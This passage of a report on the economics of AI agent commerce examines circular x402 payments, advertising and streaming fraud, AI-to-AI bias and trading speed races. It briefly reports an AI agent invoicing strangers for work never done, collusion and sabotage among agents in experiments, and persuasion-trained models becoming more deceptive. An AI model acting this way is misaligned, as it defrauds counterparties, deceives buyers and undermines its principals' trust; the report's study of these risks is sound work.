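The people in Project Deal were colleagues who would keep seeing each other at work. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive, and that companies may learn to design their offers to catch an agent's attention. The fake awards in the Microsoft simulation are a mild version of this, because the researchers wrote them in advance and the businesses could not try new tricks and learn which ones worked, as a hostile seller could.

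Some agents may behave badly even without a hostile owner. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned any revenue. One had invoiced strangers for $12,431 for work it had never done, and the company immediately cancelled the invoices. If agents received such invoices and paid them automatically, the payments would look like sales.

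We also don't know what happens when the same agents deal with each other repeatedly. The negotiations in the competition were single encounters, and the agents in the Microsoft market did not learn from past orders. Repeated dealing could make agents more honest, because a restaurant that lied about live music would lose its next order. It could also give sellers' agents time to learn to keep prices high together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage among Claude agents in experiments, and says it is still very uncertain how agents will behave at scale.

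Trade between firms might offer some of the largest gains. Many firms buy from more small suppliers than their staff could negotiate with, so agents could make deals that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Walmart began using automated negotiation for this purpose in 2022, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. *When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)*, a study of bargaining in supply chains, warns that systematic errors would multiply across those contracts along with the gains. If an agent overpays by 2% on 10,000 small orders, it only moves money to the suppliers, but if it misreads what the factory needs, it could fill a warehouse with parts that nobody can use.

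## How much recorded agent payment is genuine trade

In the trials, researchers knew whom each agent represented and could ask those people about their deals. Payment records cover far more activity, but they show only that money moved. The largest public record of programs paying each other, from the x402 protocol that began at Coinbase, contains well over a hundred million payments, most of them between accounts that appear linked.

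### How an x402 payment works

In 1997, engineers reserved the web status code 402 for "Payment Required", expecting that paying for a page would become routine. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, fixed card fees made charges under a dollar uneconomic, and the web came to rely on advertising instead. Coinbase put the code to use in May 2025.

Suppose an agent wants tomorrow's weather forecast for one town, and the price is a cent:

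1. The agent requests the forecast from a server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the currency it accepts.
3. The agent signs a permission to transfer one cent's worth of a stablecoin, usually the dollar-pegged USDC, and repeats the request.
4. A relayer, which x402 calls a *facilitator*, checks the permission, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network fee.
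5. The server sends the forecast.

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, and anyone can read the ones x402 uses. Each completed payment, or *settlement*, appears there with an amount, a time and the addresses of the two wallets. The ledger doesn't show what the agent bought, whether the forecast arrived or who owns the wallets. The payer may not be an AI system, since a simple script can follow the same five steps.

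### Why settlements are cheap to manufacture

The seller of weather data described earlier has her own agents buy from her. She puts $100 in one wallet, pays a cent from it to another of her wallets 10,000 times, and then moves the $100 back. This adds 10,000 settlements and $100 in apparent sales to her record, and she still has her $100. The facilitator pays the network fees of about $26.

The $26 figure is based on an estimate by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, the most thorough study of x402 so far. They counted 136.7 million settlements on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, and calculated that reproducing all of them would cost about $355,583 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent each. Their rough estimate ranges from $96,000 to $554,000, but even the highest figure is small for more than a hundred million apparent sales.

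Sellers have reasons to want a high payment count. Public rankings sort x402 services by completed payments, and promoters of some cryptocurrency tokens cite the number of settlements. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging a fee for each settlement, and the daily count began its largest sustained fall. Some large groups of wallets also shut down that month, so Ling and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall the fee caused.

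People still treat the number of recorded agent payments as a measure of trade. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) calls the headline volumes "significant" and cites more than 150 million x402 transactions. The data provider Dune goes further and classifies these settlements, with high confidence, as commerce between businesses, according to its guide *Agentic payments*.

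### Following the money

The settlements Ling and colleagues counted were worth $44.1 million and took place between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. Nothing on the blockchain marks a transfer as x402, so they looked for transfers that used the kind of signed permission x402 uses and went through one of 30 known facilitators. Dropping the facilitator requirement would have added only 3.6 million settlements but raised the total value to $772 million.

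Investigators of fake trading usually separate real sales from circular ones by looking for payments at highly regular intervals, identical amounts, and many accounts funded from the same source. These signs work when honest customers are people, but honest agents can show the same signs. An agent that pays a tenth of a cent every minute to check the weather makes regular, identical payments, and a company that runs wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account.

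Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control. A seller may legitimately receive thousands of identical payments from wallets that share a funder. But an ordinary sale gives her no reason to send the takings back to whoever funded her customers. They traced the money that went into the paying wallets and out of the receiving ones, grouped wallets that appeared to belong together, and sorted the settlements like this:

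| Where the money went | Share of settlements | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a completely closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| To a linked wallet, in a group that some money left | 63.78% | 16.82% | 9 cents |
| To someone outside any group they could identify | 15.02% | 29.09% | 63 cents |

More than half the recorded payment value was provably circular. Most of these payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. Another four groups circulated $779,489 internally, and none of it left.

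The evidence for links between wallets is less certain. Ling and colleagues linked wallets if they shared a funder that had funded almost no other wallets, or if their addresses had matching patterns unlikely to arise by chance. The biggest groups also showed other signs of a link, such as most of their wallets starting up on the same day. If every group without a second sign consisted of independent buyers and sellers, circular and linked payments together would still make up 72% of settlements, down from 85%.

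### One group of wallets

The largest single recipient is an address that a payment service called lnpay advertises as its own. In outline, the money around it moved as follows:

1. A funding wallet put in $10,000 and supplied 337 other wallets with $40 or $50 at a time.
2. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address, averaging 1.3 cents each. They paid no outside sellers.
3. Out of the $415,765 that lnpay's address received, $408,848 went back to the funding wallet.

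The original $10,000 would have to circulate about 42 times to produce that total. The 337 wallets also received $1.26 million through x402, all but $314 of it from each other.

Because the remaining $6,917 left the group, Ling and colleagues counted these payments as linked rather than provably circular. Counting them as circular would have raised the circular share of settlements from 21% to 44%. The researchers make no claim about lnpay's intentions or whether it has real customers who pay in some other way.

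The number of wallets making payments also fell, when a growing market would be expected to add them. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made an average of 23 payments each. By December, only 46,791 wallets were making payments, with an average of 920 each.

Moving money in circles wastes little, since the network fees for the operators that Ling and colleagues could identify came to about $241,000. People who believe the count and build services for customers who don't exist may lose more. In June 2026 Coinbase's public catalogue listed 25,163 services that took payment on Base. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings. All the listings together directed payment to only 811 recipients, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

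### From $188,000 to $20 million

Ling and colleagues put the value of independent trade on Base between $187,861 and $20.26 million, a hundredfold range. The lower figure includes only payments to sellers in Coinbase's catalogue from payers with no visible link to them. The upper figure includes every dollar that was not provably circular.

Two sums account for the gap. About $12.6 million went to outside addresses that were not in the catalogue. Some of these may be private businesses and others ordinary wallets. Another $7.4 million stayed within linked groups, where it might reflect service to real customers. Counting the same ledger more carefully would not settle either question, because the ledger does not show who owns the wallets or what the payments were for.

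Even the lower figure could include some self-dealing, since two wallets with the same owner may have no visible link. Ling and colleagues also trained statistical models to recognise wallets that behaved like fake customers, and the models flagged 88% of payers outside the identified groups. But the people who labelled the training examples judged wallets by their behaviour, and they may have mistaken legitimate bots for fake customers.

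Even a payment between independent parties isn't necessarily useful. The first surge in x402 payments, in October 2025, followed the launch of PING, a token that people obtained by paying through the protocol. Someone who buys a token only to resell it at a higher price may take that profit from the next buyer, so the payment may create little or no surplus.

### Why other counts differ

TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, studied a longer period and added the blockchains Solana and Polygon. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), its report, starts with $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements since May 2025. TRM removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, or 49%, which is close to the 46% that Ling and colleagues could not prove circular.

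The similarity is partly coincidental. A group like lnpay's, with 337 paying wallets, would pass all three of TRM's screens as Hodge describes them, but an honest new seller with nine customers would fail.

TRM used two tests to estimate how much of the $25.62 million came from AI agents. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required months of activity, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. About 7.5% of the money ($1.9 million) passed the looser test, and about 0.6% ($150,000) passed the stricter one. Hodge puts the current volume from agents at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

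These very low figures depend on the assumption that a real agent shops around. Hodge acknowledges that many agents may do one job and pay one service the same price every time, in which case TRM would mistake them for scripts. The surplus from a sale also doesn't depend on whether the payer is an AI agent. A forecast that saves a farmer's crop is just as useful to her if a script bought it instead of an agent. TRM's figures are therefore better evidence of how little AI agents spend than of how much x402 trade is genuine.

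Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, was much more optimistic in an October 2026 report on North America. It counted 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). More than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90% of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier, which suggests that developers are paying for continuing work.

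We would expect busy agents to spend quickly and receive frequent deposits. A group of wallets under one controller could produce the same pattern, because its operator also fills wallets automatically and spends the money immediately. In one group that Ling and colleagues traced, the money returned 16 seconds after it reached a paying wallet. Fast spending and frequent deposits are therefore not evidence that the seller is independent.

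Chainalysis's total is almost the same as the 136.7 million from Ling and colleagues, even though Ling and colleagues' count stops three months earlier. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted 9.7 million payments of this type on Base in August alone, so Chainalysis and Ling and colleagues probably counted payments differently.

The choice of rule has an even larger effect on dollar values. Bitquery's $2.6 billion for August covers every payment that used the same kind of signed permission as x402 on five blockchains. Nearly nine-tenths of the money was people moving their own stablecoins from one blockchain to another. In March, Bloomberg, citing x402's website, reported that agents had made $24 million of payments in 30 days. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine found about $3 million on the blockchain for the same 30 days, and $1.6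 million after an analyst removed suspected circular payments.

### The case for real customers

Linked payments may reflect real customers who pay outside the network. Suppose a company sells a research assistant for $20 a month by card. For each lookup the assistant makes, one of the company's wallets pays another a cent through x402 to track usage. If a customer makes 1,000 lookups in a month, the blockchain records 1,000 payments totaling $10, when the customer actually made one purchase for $20. Ling and colleagues accept that some groups may work like this, and compare such payments to entries in a payment processor's own books.

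They also looked for signs of human customers by measuring how much each frequent payer's activity varied over the day, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The median was 0.79 for payers of services in the catalogue that had no identified operator, compared with 0.12 for the linked groups and 0.08 for provably circular payers. Steady activity makes it less likely that a person is behind each payment, but doesn't rule it out, because agents can work through the night and a company might use the same wallet for customers in many time zones. A small share of the linked payers did show a strong daily rhythm.

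Testing is another innocent explanation. Developers need to try out the payment systems they build, often by paying themselves, and sending 50 one-cent payments to check that a service works is useful. Early records from any new network would contain many such payments. Testing may well explain the hundreds of catalogue sellers who earned a few dollars or less. It is a less convincing explanation for three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in two weeks, although large systems need large tests.

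Bitquery found that 97% of the 95 sellers on Base with at least 1,000 payments in July were still receiving payments in August, compared with 5% of those with fewer than ten. But continued payments can also come from a loop. One wallet on Base sent 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days, about three every second. That wallet and a loop of one-cent payments on Polygon accounted for 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents. The rest, about 2.2 million payments a month, were spread across thousands of buyers and sellers.

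People plainly use some of the services on sale. Levine, an investor at the venture firm a16z crypto, lists web scraping at a cent a query and a service that sells contact details to sales teams' AI agents. A company that needs one query can buy it without opening an account or subscribing. Levine bought the data for his own article this way for 47 cents.

Such small sales can be worth making. If a query is worth 3 cents to the buyer and costs the seller a tenth of a cent to answer, a network fee of a quarter of a cent still leaves a surplus of 2.65 cents. Levine thinks the technology matters more than present volumes, because large companies are building it for a time when agents do most of the buying. This may be right, but the payments made so far are weak evidence for it.

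### Agent purchases outside x402

x402 is only one part of agent commerce. Visa separates purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as booking a flight, from the tiny payments that programs make to each other for data or computing. The first kind fits easily on existing card networks, so most of it never appears in x402's records.

Reliable totals for card purchases by agents are scarce. In January 2026, Flagship Advisory Partners found no data on agent payments and judged them still negligible (*Flagship Market Tracker*, 2026). Later figures from the same consultancy show that visits to shopping sites from AI tools rose about thirteenfold, but those visits did not necessarily lead to purchases. Most of the large numbers are forecasts. Activant Capital cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that agents could handle $190 billion to $385 billion of American online spending in 2030.

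The best recent figure is the $20 million in agent orders that Stripe recorded over the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about as much as the highest estimate of independent x402 trade on Base over 280 days. Those were among the busiest shopping days of the year, so the gap is probably smaller at other times. Much of the spending Stripe recorded was also not trade between agents.

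Outsiders can't trace card payments as Ling and colleagues traced x402 payments, so they can't check Stripe's figure that way. But card fees make self-dealing expensive. OpenZeppelin (2026) puts the minimum fee at about 30 cents a payment. At that rate, the weather seller would pay about $3,000 in fees to send herself 10,000 one-cent payments.

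## Advertising and content whose audience is machines

A publisher who fakes visits to his own website gets money from an advertiser for each visit, while the weather seller who pays herself gets back only her own money. Programs have bought advertising space from other programs for well over a decade, so advertising already offers plenty of evidence about markets where nobody checks whether a person is present.

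### How programs sell an advert

When a cyclist opens a web page about brakes, the space beside the text is often still unsold. While the page loads, the following happens:

1. A *selling platform*, which acts for the publisher, announces the space to several *buying platforms*. It passes on details such as the page's address, the type of device and the visitor's rough location.
2. Each buying platform estimates what a view by this visitor is worth to the advertisers it acts for, and bids.
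3. The selling platform accepts the highest bid, and the winner's advert appears.
4. Measurement software records that the advert loaded, and often whether it was on the visible part of the screen.

All this takes a fraction of a second. The helmet maker's money later passes from the buying platform to the selling platform to the publisher, and each keeps a share. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, tracks those shares using the platforms' records. In its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), the better-performing half of advertisers spent 14.3% of their money on buying platforms, data and other buying-side costs. Selling platforms received 12.8%, and publishers received the remaining 72.9%. These figures leave out agency fees. In the first quarter of 2026, a thousand views cost $4.42, or less than half a cent each.

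The auction begins when a program reports that somebody has opened a page. If the visitor was a bot, the platforms can still run the auction, record the view and take their percentages. The publisher may control the bot, or may have bought visitors from a company without asking where it gets them.

Everyone in the chain except the advertiser earns something when a false view counts as real. *Will We Permit Malicious Bots To Roam The Agentic Ad Ecosystem?* (2026), a MediaPost opinion column, questions whether the industry wants to remove bots. But platforms also want advertisers to come back. Google automatically credits advertisers for invalid traffic it detects, and *Google Ads launches Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that Google now shows advertisers how much this has saved them.

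In September 2025 the security company HUMAN described a fraud it named SlopAds, which used 224 Android apps that people had downloaded more than 38 million times. The apps secretly opened web pages on people's phones, including game and news sites that belonged to the fraudsters, and clicked on the adverts there. At its peak the operation produced 2.3 billion ad requests a day, though many requests never lead to a sale. HUMAN chose the name partly because the apps looked mass-produced and partly because the fraudsters' server hosted AI-themed services, but it did not show that AI had made every app. By August 2026 advertising executives were calling on Apple, Google and other app store owners to do more about mobile fraud, according to MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026).

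### What happens to $100

Suppose the helmet maker spends $100 and bots account for 10% of the views. With the shares above, the money goes to:

| Recipient | From all views | From fake views |
|---|---|---|
| Buying platforms, data and related costs | $14.30 | $1.43 |
| Selling platforms | $12.80 | $1.28 |
| Publishers | $72.90 | $7.29 |

The helmet maker paid $10 for nothing. If the dishonest publisher spent $2 on servers and software, he made a $5.29 profit. Most of the $10 only changed hands. The real loss is the $2 of computing, the small cost of running pointless auctions, and whatever good the missing adverts would have done.

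But a profit of $5.29 will attract other fraudsters, and their efforts may use up nearly all of the $7.29, as in Tullock's contests. Advertisers and platforms also have to pay for software to catch the fraudsters, which puts them in the position of Turner's farmers.

If advertisers expect the fraud, honest publishers bear the loss instead. Suppose the helmet maker thinks a thousand real views are worth $10. Knowing that a tenth of views are fake, it bids $9. Its $100 then buys 11,111 views, of which 10,000 are real. It would have bought the same number of real views at $10 per thousand in a market without bots, so it loses nothing. Honest publishers supply the same 10,000 real views but get $65.61 instead of $72.90, and the fraudster gets the other $7.29.

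The platforms collect $27.10 in every version of this example. As a group, they gain from fraud only if it brings more advertising money into the market, although a lax platform can take business from a strict one.

### Why estimates range from 0.1% to 40%

Nobody knows the true rate of invalid traffic. ANA (2026) found that it accounted for 0.1% of spending in the second quarter. EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from Anura, a fraud-detection company, which put the global rate at 26% in January and 40% in June.

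Other companies that sell fraud protection have published figures in between. Lunio found an average invalid traffic rate of 8.51% and estimated the worldwide loss in 2025 at $63 billion. Lunio had analysed clicks on six advertising platforms, according to MediaPost's *Ad Spend Wasted On Invalid Traffic Reaches $63B* (2026). Fraudlogix's *The State of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026) uses data from the company's own sensor network.

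Loss totals in the billions come from multiplying a sample's rate by a whole market's revenue. Spider Labs' *New Analysis Finds 64.9% of Ad Fraud Comes From Repeat Actors* (2026) explains that the company took the average rate among its own clients and applied it to all $294.6 billion of American digital advertising revenue. Doing the same with the other rates gives very different losses:

| Source | What it counted | Invalid share | Implied American loss |
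|---|---|---|---|
| ANA | Participating advertisers' spending, second quarter of 2026 | 0.1% | $0.3 billion |
| Spider Labs | Its clients' traffic, 2025 | 4.81% | $14.2 billion |
| Lunio | 2.7 billion clicks, August 2024 to July 2025 | 8.51% | $25.1 billion |
| Fraudlogix | 105.7 billion views, 2025 | 20.64% | $60.8 billion |

(Fraudlogix's own estimate of American spending at risk is about $37 billion, so it must have done the sum differently.)

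Differences between the samples explain some of the gap. In the first quarter, the ANA benchmark covered 66 advertisers, which spent a combined $160 million and had all asked their suppliers for detailed records. Advertisers who do that probably avoid the worst websites. Fraudlogix's sensors cover views that careful advertisers might never have bought.

Bots' share of views can also be larger than their share of ad spending, because fake views may sell for less. If bots account for 20% of views but those views sell for a quarter of the normal price, only about 6% of the spending goes to fake views.

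The Media Rating Council, which sets measurement standards for the industry, counts traffic as invalid if it comes from "spiders, bots, etc.", as Pixalate (2026) quotes it. That includes harmless programs, such as those that index pages for search engines, so a high rate of invalid traffic doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of fraud.

Bots can cost advertisers money even when no one is committing fraud. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) examined the identifiers that advertising companies use to recognise people as they move between websites. The study used a crawler from HTTP Archive, a project that records how web pages are built. The crawler openly identifies itself as a bot, but many identity companies still gave it an identifier. Advertisers could then mistake it for a real person, bid to show it an advert, and pay if they won the auction.

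Firms that measure ad fraud also disagree about whether it is rising. Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026) reports that the rate among its clients rose from 4.81% in 2025 to 5.58% in the first half of 2026. But Fraudlogix's *Ad Fraud Statistics* (2026) reports a fall to 18.12% in the first quarter. DoubleVerify, which measures campaigns for advertisers, found that rates in 2025 fell by 41% in North America and 45% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. PPC Land (2026) adds that in some campaigns without protection, AI bots clicked up to ten times as often as people did. Fraud could be rising for advertisers who take few precautions even as it falls for more careful ones.

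The ANA figure is probably a fair guide to what careful buyers lose, but there may also be fraud that nobody measured. Views that no software could measure took 10.4% of second-quarter spending among the better-performing half of advertisers and 22.7% among the rest. Careful buyers also lose far more to other problems than to known bots. Adverts that never appeared on the visible part of a screen took 10.1% of all spending, about a hundred times the share lost to invalid traffic.

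### Songs that only bots play

Music streaming has the clearest case of machines making content for machines. The US Department of Justice indictment *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) alleges that Smith, a musician from North Carolina, acquired hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs and had bots play them billions of times.

Smith started in 2017 with music made by people, but there wasn't enough of it. The streaming services would notice if bots played a few songs millions of times. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who was soon supplying thousands of songs a week and described them to him as "instant music" rather than music. The fake plays were much harder to spot when they were spread over that many songs. Smith gave the tracks randomly generated titles and artist names such as "Calm Baseball".

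In an email to himself in October 2017, Smith worked out what 1,040 bot accounts could earn at 636 songs a day each:

1,040 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day

At his estimate of half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. The operation later grew much larger. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the bots played 80.9 million songs in one month of 2023.

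Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The indictment alleged that he took in more than $10 million. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, Stereogum reported. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) calls this the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States.

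### Why real musicians pay

The songs and the listeners were artificial, but the profit came from real people. Smith spent $1.3 million of his royalties on debit cards that paid for the bots' subscriptions. If his bots had been the only subscribers, he would have lost money, because a streaming service keeps part of every subscription. He profited because streaming services put a share of everybody's subscriptions into a common pool and divide it according to the number of plays.

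Suppose 1,000 people pay $10 a month each and the service puts 70% of that, or $7,000, into the pool. Between them they play a million songs, so each play earns a musician 0.7 cents. Now a fraudster adds ten bot accounts, which cost $100 and put another $70 into the pool. At Smith's rate of 636 songs a day, they add 190,800 plays in a month. The fraudster's share is

190,800 / 1,190,800 × $7,070 ≈ $1,133

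Real musicians get $5,937 instead of $7,000. Of the $1,063 they lose, $1,033 is the fraudster's profit before his computing costs, and $30 is what the service kept from the bots' subscriptions. Subscribers pay the same as before and hear the same songs, so they have no reason to notice.

Smith's lawyers argued that he had not really affected any artists or songwriters, but Cooke reports that the prosecution disputed this. A loss of a few million dollars a year, spread over everyone with music on the big services, may well be too small for any one musician to notice, but together they still lose the full amount.

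This particular scheme would be unprofitable if each subscriber's $7 went only to the musicians that subscriber played, because the ten bot accounts could never bring in more than the $70 paid for them. The test here is whether other people's money comes in, whereas in the x402 records it was whether money left the payer's control.

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the best figures on how common such music has become. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Those tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays. Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, and it does not pay royalties on plays it identifies as fake.

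If the 85% figure still holds, non-fraudulent plays of AI music make up roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. The share is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editors' playlists. The estimate also depends on Deezer's software correctly recognising AI music and fake plays, and Deezer sells the software that recognises AI music.

### What people see and what nobody sees

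Many AI-made tracks have no audience, human or machine. In July 2026 Deezer decided to delete those that nobody had played for at least six months, along with tracks that fraudsters had used, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. An unplayed song wastes computing and storage but, unlike a song played by bots, doesn't reduce anyone else's royalties.

Other AI music does reach people. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of those who used streaming services thought their playlists had none. One track is very little, and people who switch services may not be typical. But some of them presumably chose and enjoyed those songs, and a song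 that someone enjoys has value even if one machine wrote it and another recommended it. Still, 80% of those surveyed thought AI music should be labeled.

Like the songs, the guide to adjusting bicycle brakes has value if a person uses it. Advertisers have more reason to worry about sites that exist only to carry adverts, because people may open them and get little from them. The ANA benchmark found that such sites received 1.1% of spending in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.4% in the previous quarter, and it names low-quality AI content as a growing part of the problem.

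### Writing that appeals to models

When a model chooses what people see or buy, writers have a reason to tailor their text to the model. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films. In each pair, a person had described one item and a language model the other. The models consistently tended to choose the item with the machine-written description.

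To test whether the machine-written descriptions were simply better, the researchers gave people the same kind of choice. The 13 research assistants who took part had a much weaker preference for machine-written text than the models did, and the gap was widest for consumer products. This suggests the models were responding to something people don't care about. But 13 people is a small sample, and the models are now old, with GPT-4 among the strongest tested.

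A bias like this would start another upgrade race between the two bicycle shops, since each would have to pay for a model just to keep its customers. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the price of access to a good model could act as a "gate tax" on anyone who wants agents to notice them. The agents could also choose a worse bicycle if the shop selling the best one doesn't use a model to write its descriptions.

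*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when models are trained to win over an audience. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model played the customers, voters and readers and chose between competing versions. The two small models were then trained on these choices, so that they produced more of what had won.

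The trained models became more persuasive and less honest, even though they were instructed to be truthful. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

Since the simulated customers were choosing between rival pitches, one seller's extra sales came at the other's expense. If every seller trained its model like this, the gains in sales would roughly cancel out, but the extra deception would remain. That deception could also cause trades that leave the buyer and seller worse off overall. Suppose a helmet costs $30 to make and sells for $50. A rider to whom it is worth only $20 buys it because the pitch invents a safety feature. The seller gains $20 and the rider loses $30, so together they are $10 worse off than if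 he hadn't bought it.

The experiment's audience was language models, so it is better evidence about selling to agents than about selling to people. People might be harder to fool, or fooled by different things. Real sellers also face complaints, refunds and consumer law, none of which affected the simulated sellers.

### When the machine has a customer behind it

For most of the web's history, advertisers could reasonably treat every automated visit as worthless, whether it came from a fraudster or a search engine, because bots didn't buy anything. A shopping agent is also a bot, but its visit can be valuable because it may be about to spend $50 of someone's money.

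According to MediaPost, Lunio acknowledges in its report that some agents will not count as fraudulent, although AI bots of all kinds are getting better at browsing like people. Most websites cannot tell bots from people. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten automated visitors sent by a security company in a test. Requests from AI systems to login pages also rose eightfold in six months. Some of those agents may have been logging in for their principals and others trying to break into accounts.

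Blocking every bot would now turn away real customers, but counting every bot as a person would overstate demand, even if all the agents were honest. Suppose reaching someone shopping for a helmet is worth 1.5 cents to an advertiser. If the shopper browses without an agent and opens three pages with adverts, each view is worth 0.5 cents. If the shopper's agent opens 40 pages instead, the advertiser still reaches only one potential buyer, so each view is worth about 0.04 cents, and may be worth nothing if the agent ignores adverts.

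One solution is to pay for sales instead of views. A helmet maker that pays a commission on each helmet sold doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent looked at the page, as long as the buyer keeps the helmet. Some adverts aimed at agents already work like this. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined servers that give agents tools such as search or price comparison through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. It looked for sponsored labels and codes that earn a commission on a sale. An estimated 496 of 87,958 servers, or 0.56%, put adverts in the results they sent agents. An agent that mistakes such an advert for a neutral search result could steer its principal to a worse product, as the "bowling-shoe" agent did.

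Websites can also charge the agents. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing a scheme called pay per crawl. The site sets a price, and an AI crawler must pay it to get the page. Like x402, the scheme uses the old "Payment Required" code. At $4.42 per thousand views, an advert brings in less than half a cent per view before the platforms take their share, so a publisher could earn more by charging an agent one cent per page.

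Charging for pages would make many kinds of fake traffic unprofitable, since opening a page would cost a bot more than the advert was worth. Like a marketplace's fee, the charge would not deter the party that collects it, so a publisher could still run bots on his own pages.

Identity schemes are meant to show a website who is visiting. With Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare supports, the company behind an agent attaches a digital signature to each request, and the website checks it against a key the company has published. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same idea to let a shop recognise an approved agent and learn that it is there to buy.

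A signature can show which company sent the agent, but not whether a person wants anything. The company could sign requests from a thousand agents with no shopper behind them, so somebody would still have to compare the agents' visits with their purchases. The schemes also depend on companies acting on what they learn. HTTP Archive's crawler identified itself as a bot, but identity companies still labelled it as someone worth advertising to.

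## What automated share trading and hiring show about wasteful competition

Better identity checks would stop many frauds such as fake views and fake plays, but competition between honest programs can waste money even when the market's operator knows who everyone is. Stock exchanges are the oldest large example. An exchange knows which firm sent each order, the trades move real money between separate owners, and computers now run almost the whole market. Hiring is a newer example. Applicants use AI to write to employers, and some employers use AI to screen or interview applicants.

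### Racing to an out-of-date price

Someone who wants to sell shares right away rarely finds someone who wants to buy them at the same moment. Trading firms solve this by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Investors pay the difference, called the *spread*, to trade immediately.

Suppose a firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each. Prices then jump in Chicago, and every trader watching can see that the shares are now worth £10.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while five rivals send messages to buy at £10.00. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so if a rival's message arrives first, that rival makes £50 at the firm's expense. If all six are equally fast, the firm cancels in time about one time in six.

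The firms in this race all have the same information. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed that someone would still win the £50 even if every firm got the news at the same instant and had identical equipment. Firms therefore keep paying to be slightly faster, using microwave links, undersea cables and rooftops next to exchanges. They used to measure their speed in thousandths of a second, but now measure it in millionths or even billionths.

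These races were hard to measure because ordinary trading records leave out failed attempts. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used more complete data, which Britain's financial regulator obtained through its legal powers. The data included every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in total, including the exchange's replies to firms whose messages arrived too late.

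An episode counted as a race when at least two participants tried to take the same offer, or one tried to take it while another tried to cancel it. At least one attempt had to succeed and one had to fail. The messages also had to arrive so close together, never more than half a millisecond apart, that the later sender could not have been reacting to the earlier message.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of random delays in the exchange's computers. A day's races in one share lasted 0.043 seconds in total, but 22% of FTSE 100 trading by value took place in races.

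The average race was worth only about £2, but races added up to roughly £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues estimate a total of about $5 billion a year for share markets worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. The same method gives $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy. These figures are extrapolated from nine weeks in one city, and trading firms have had more than a decade since then to change their methods.

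### Who pays for the race

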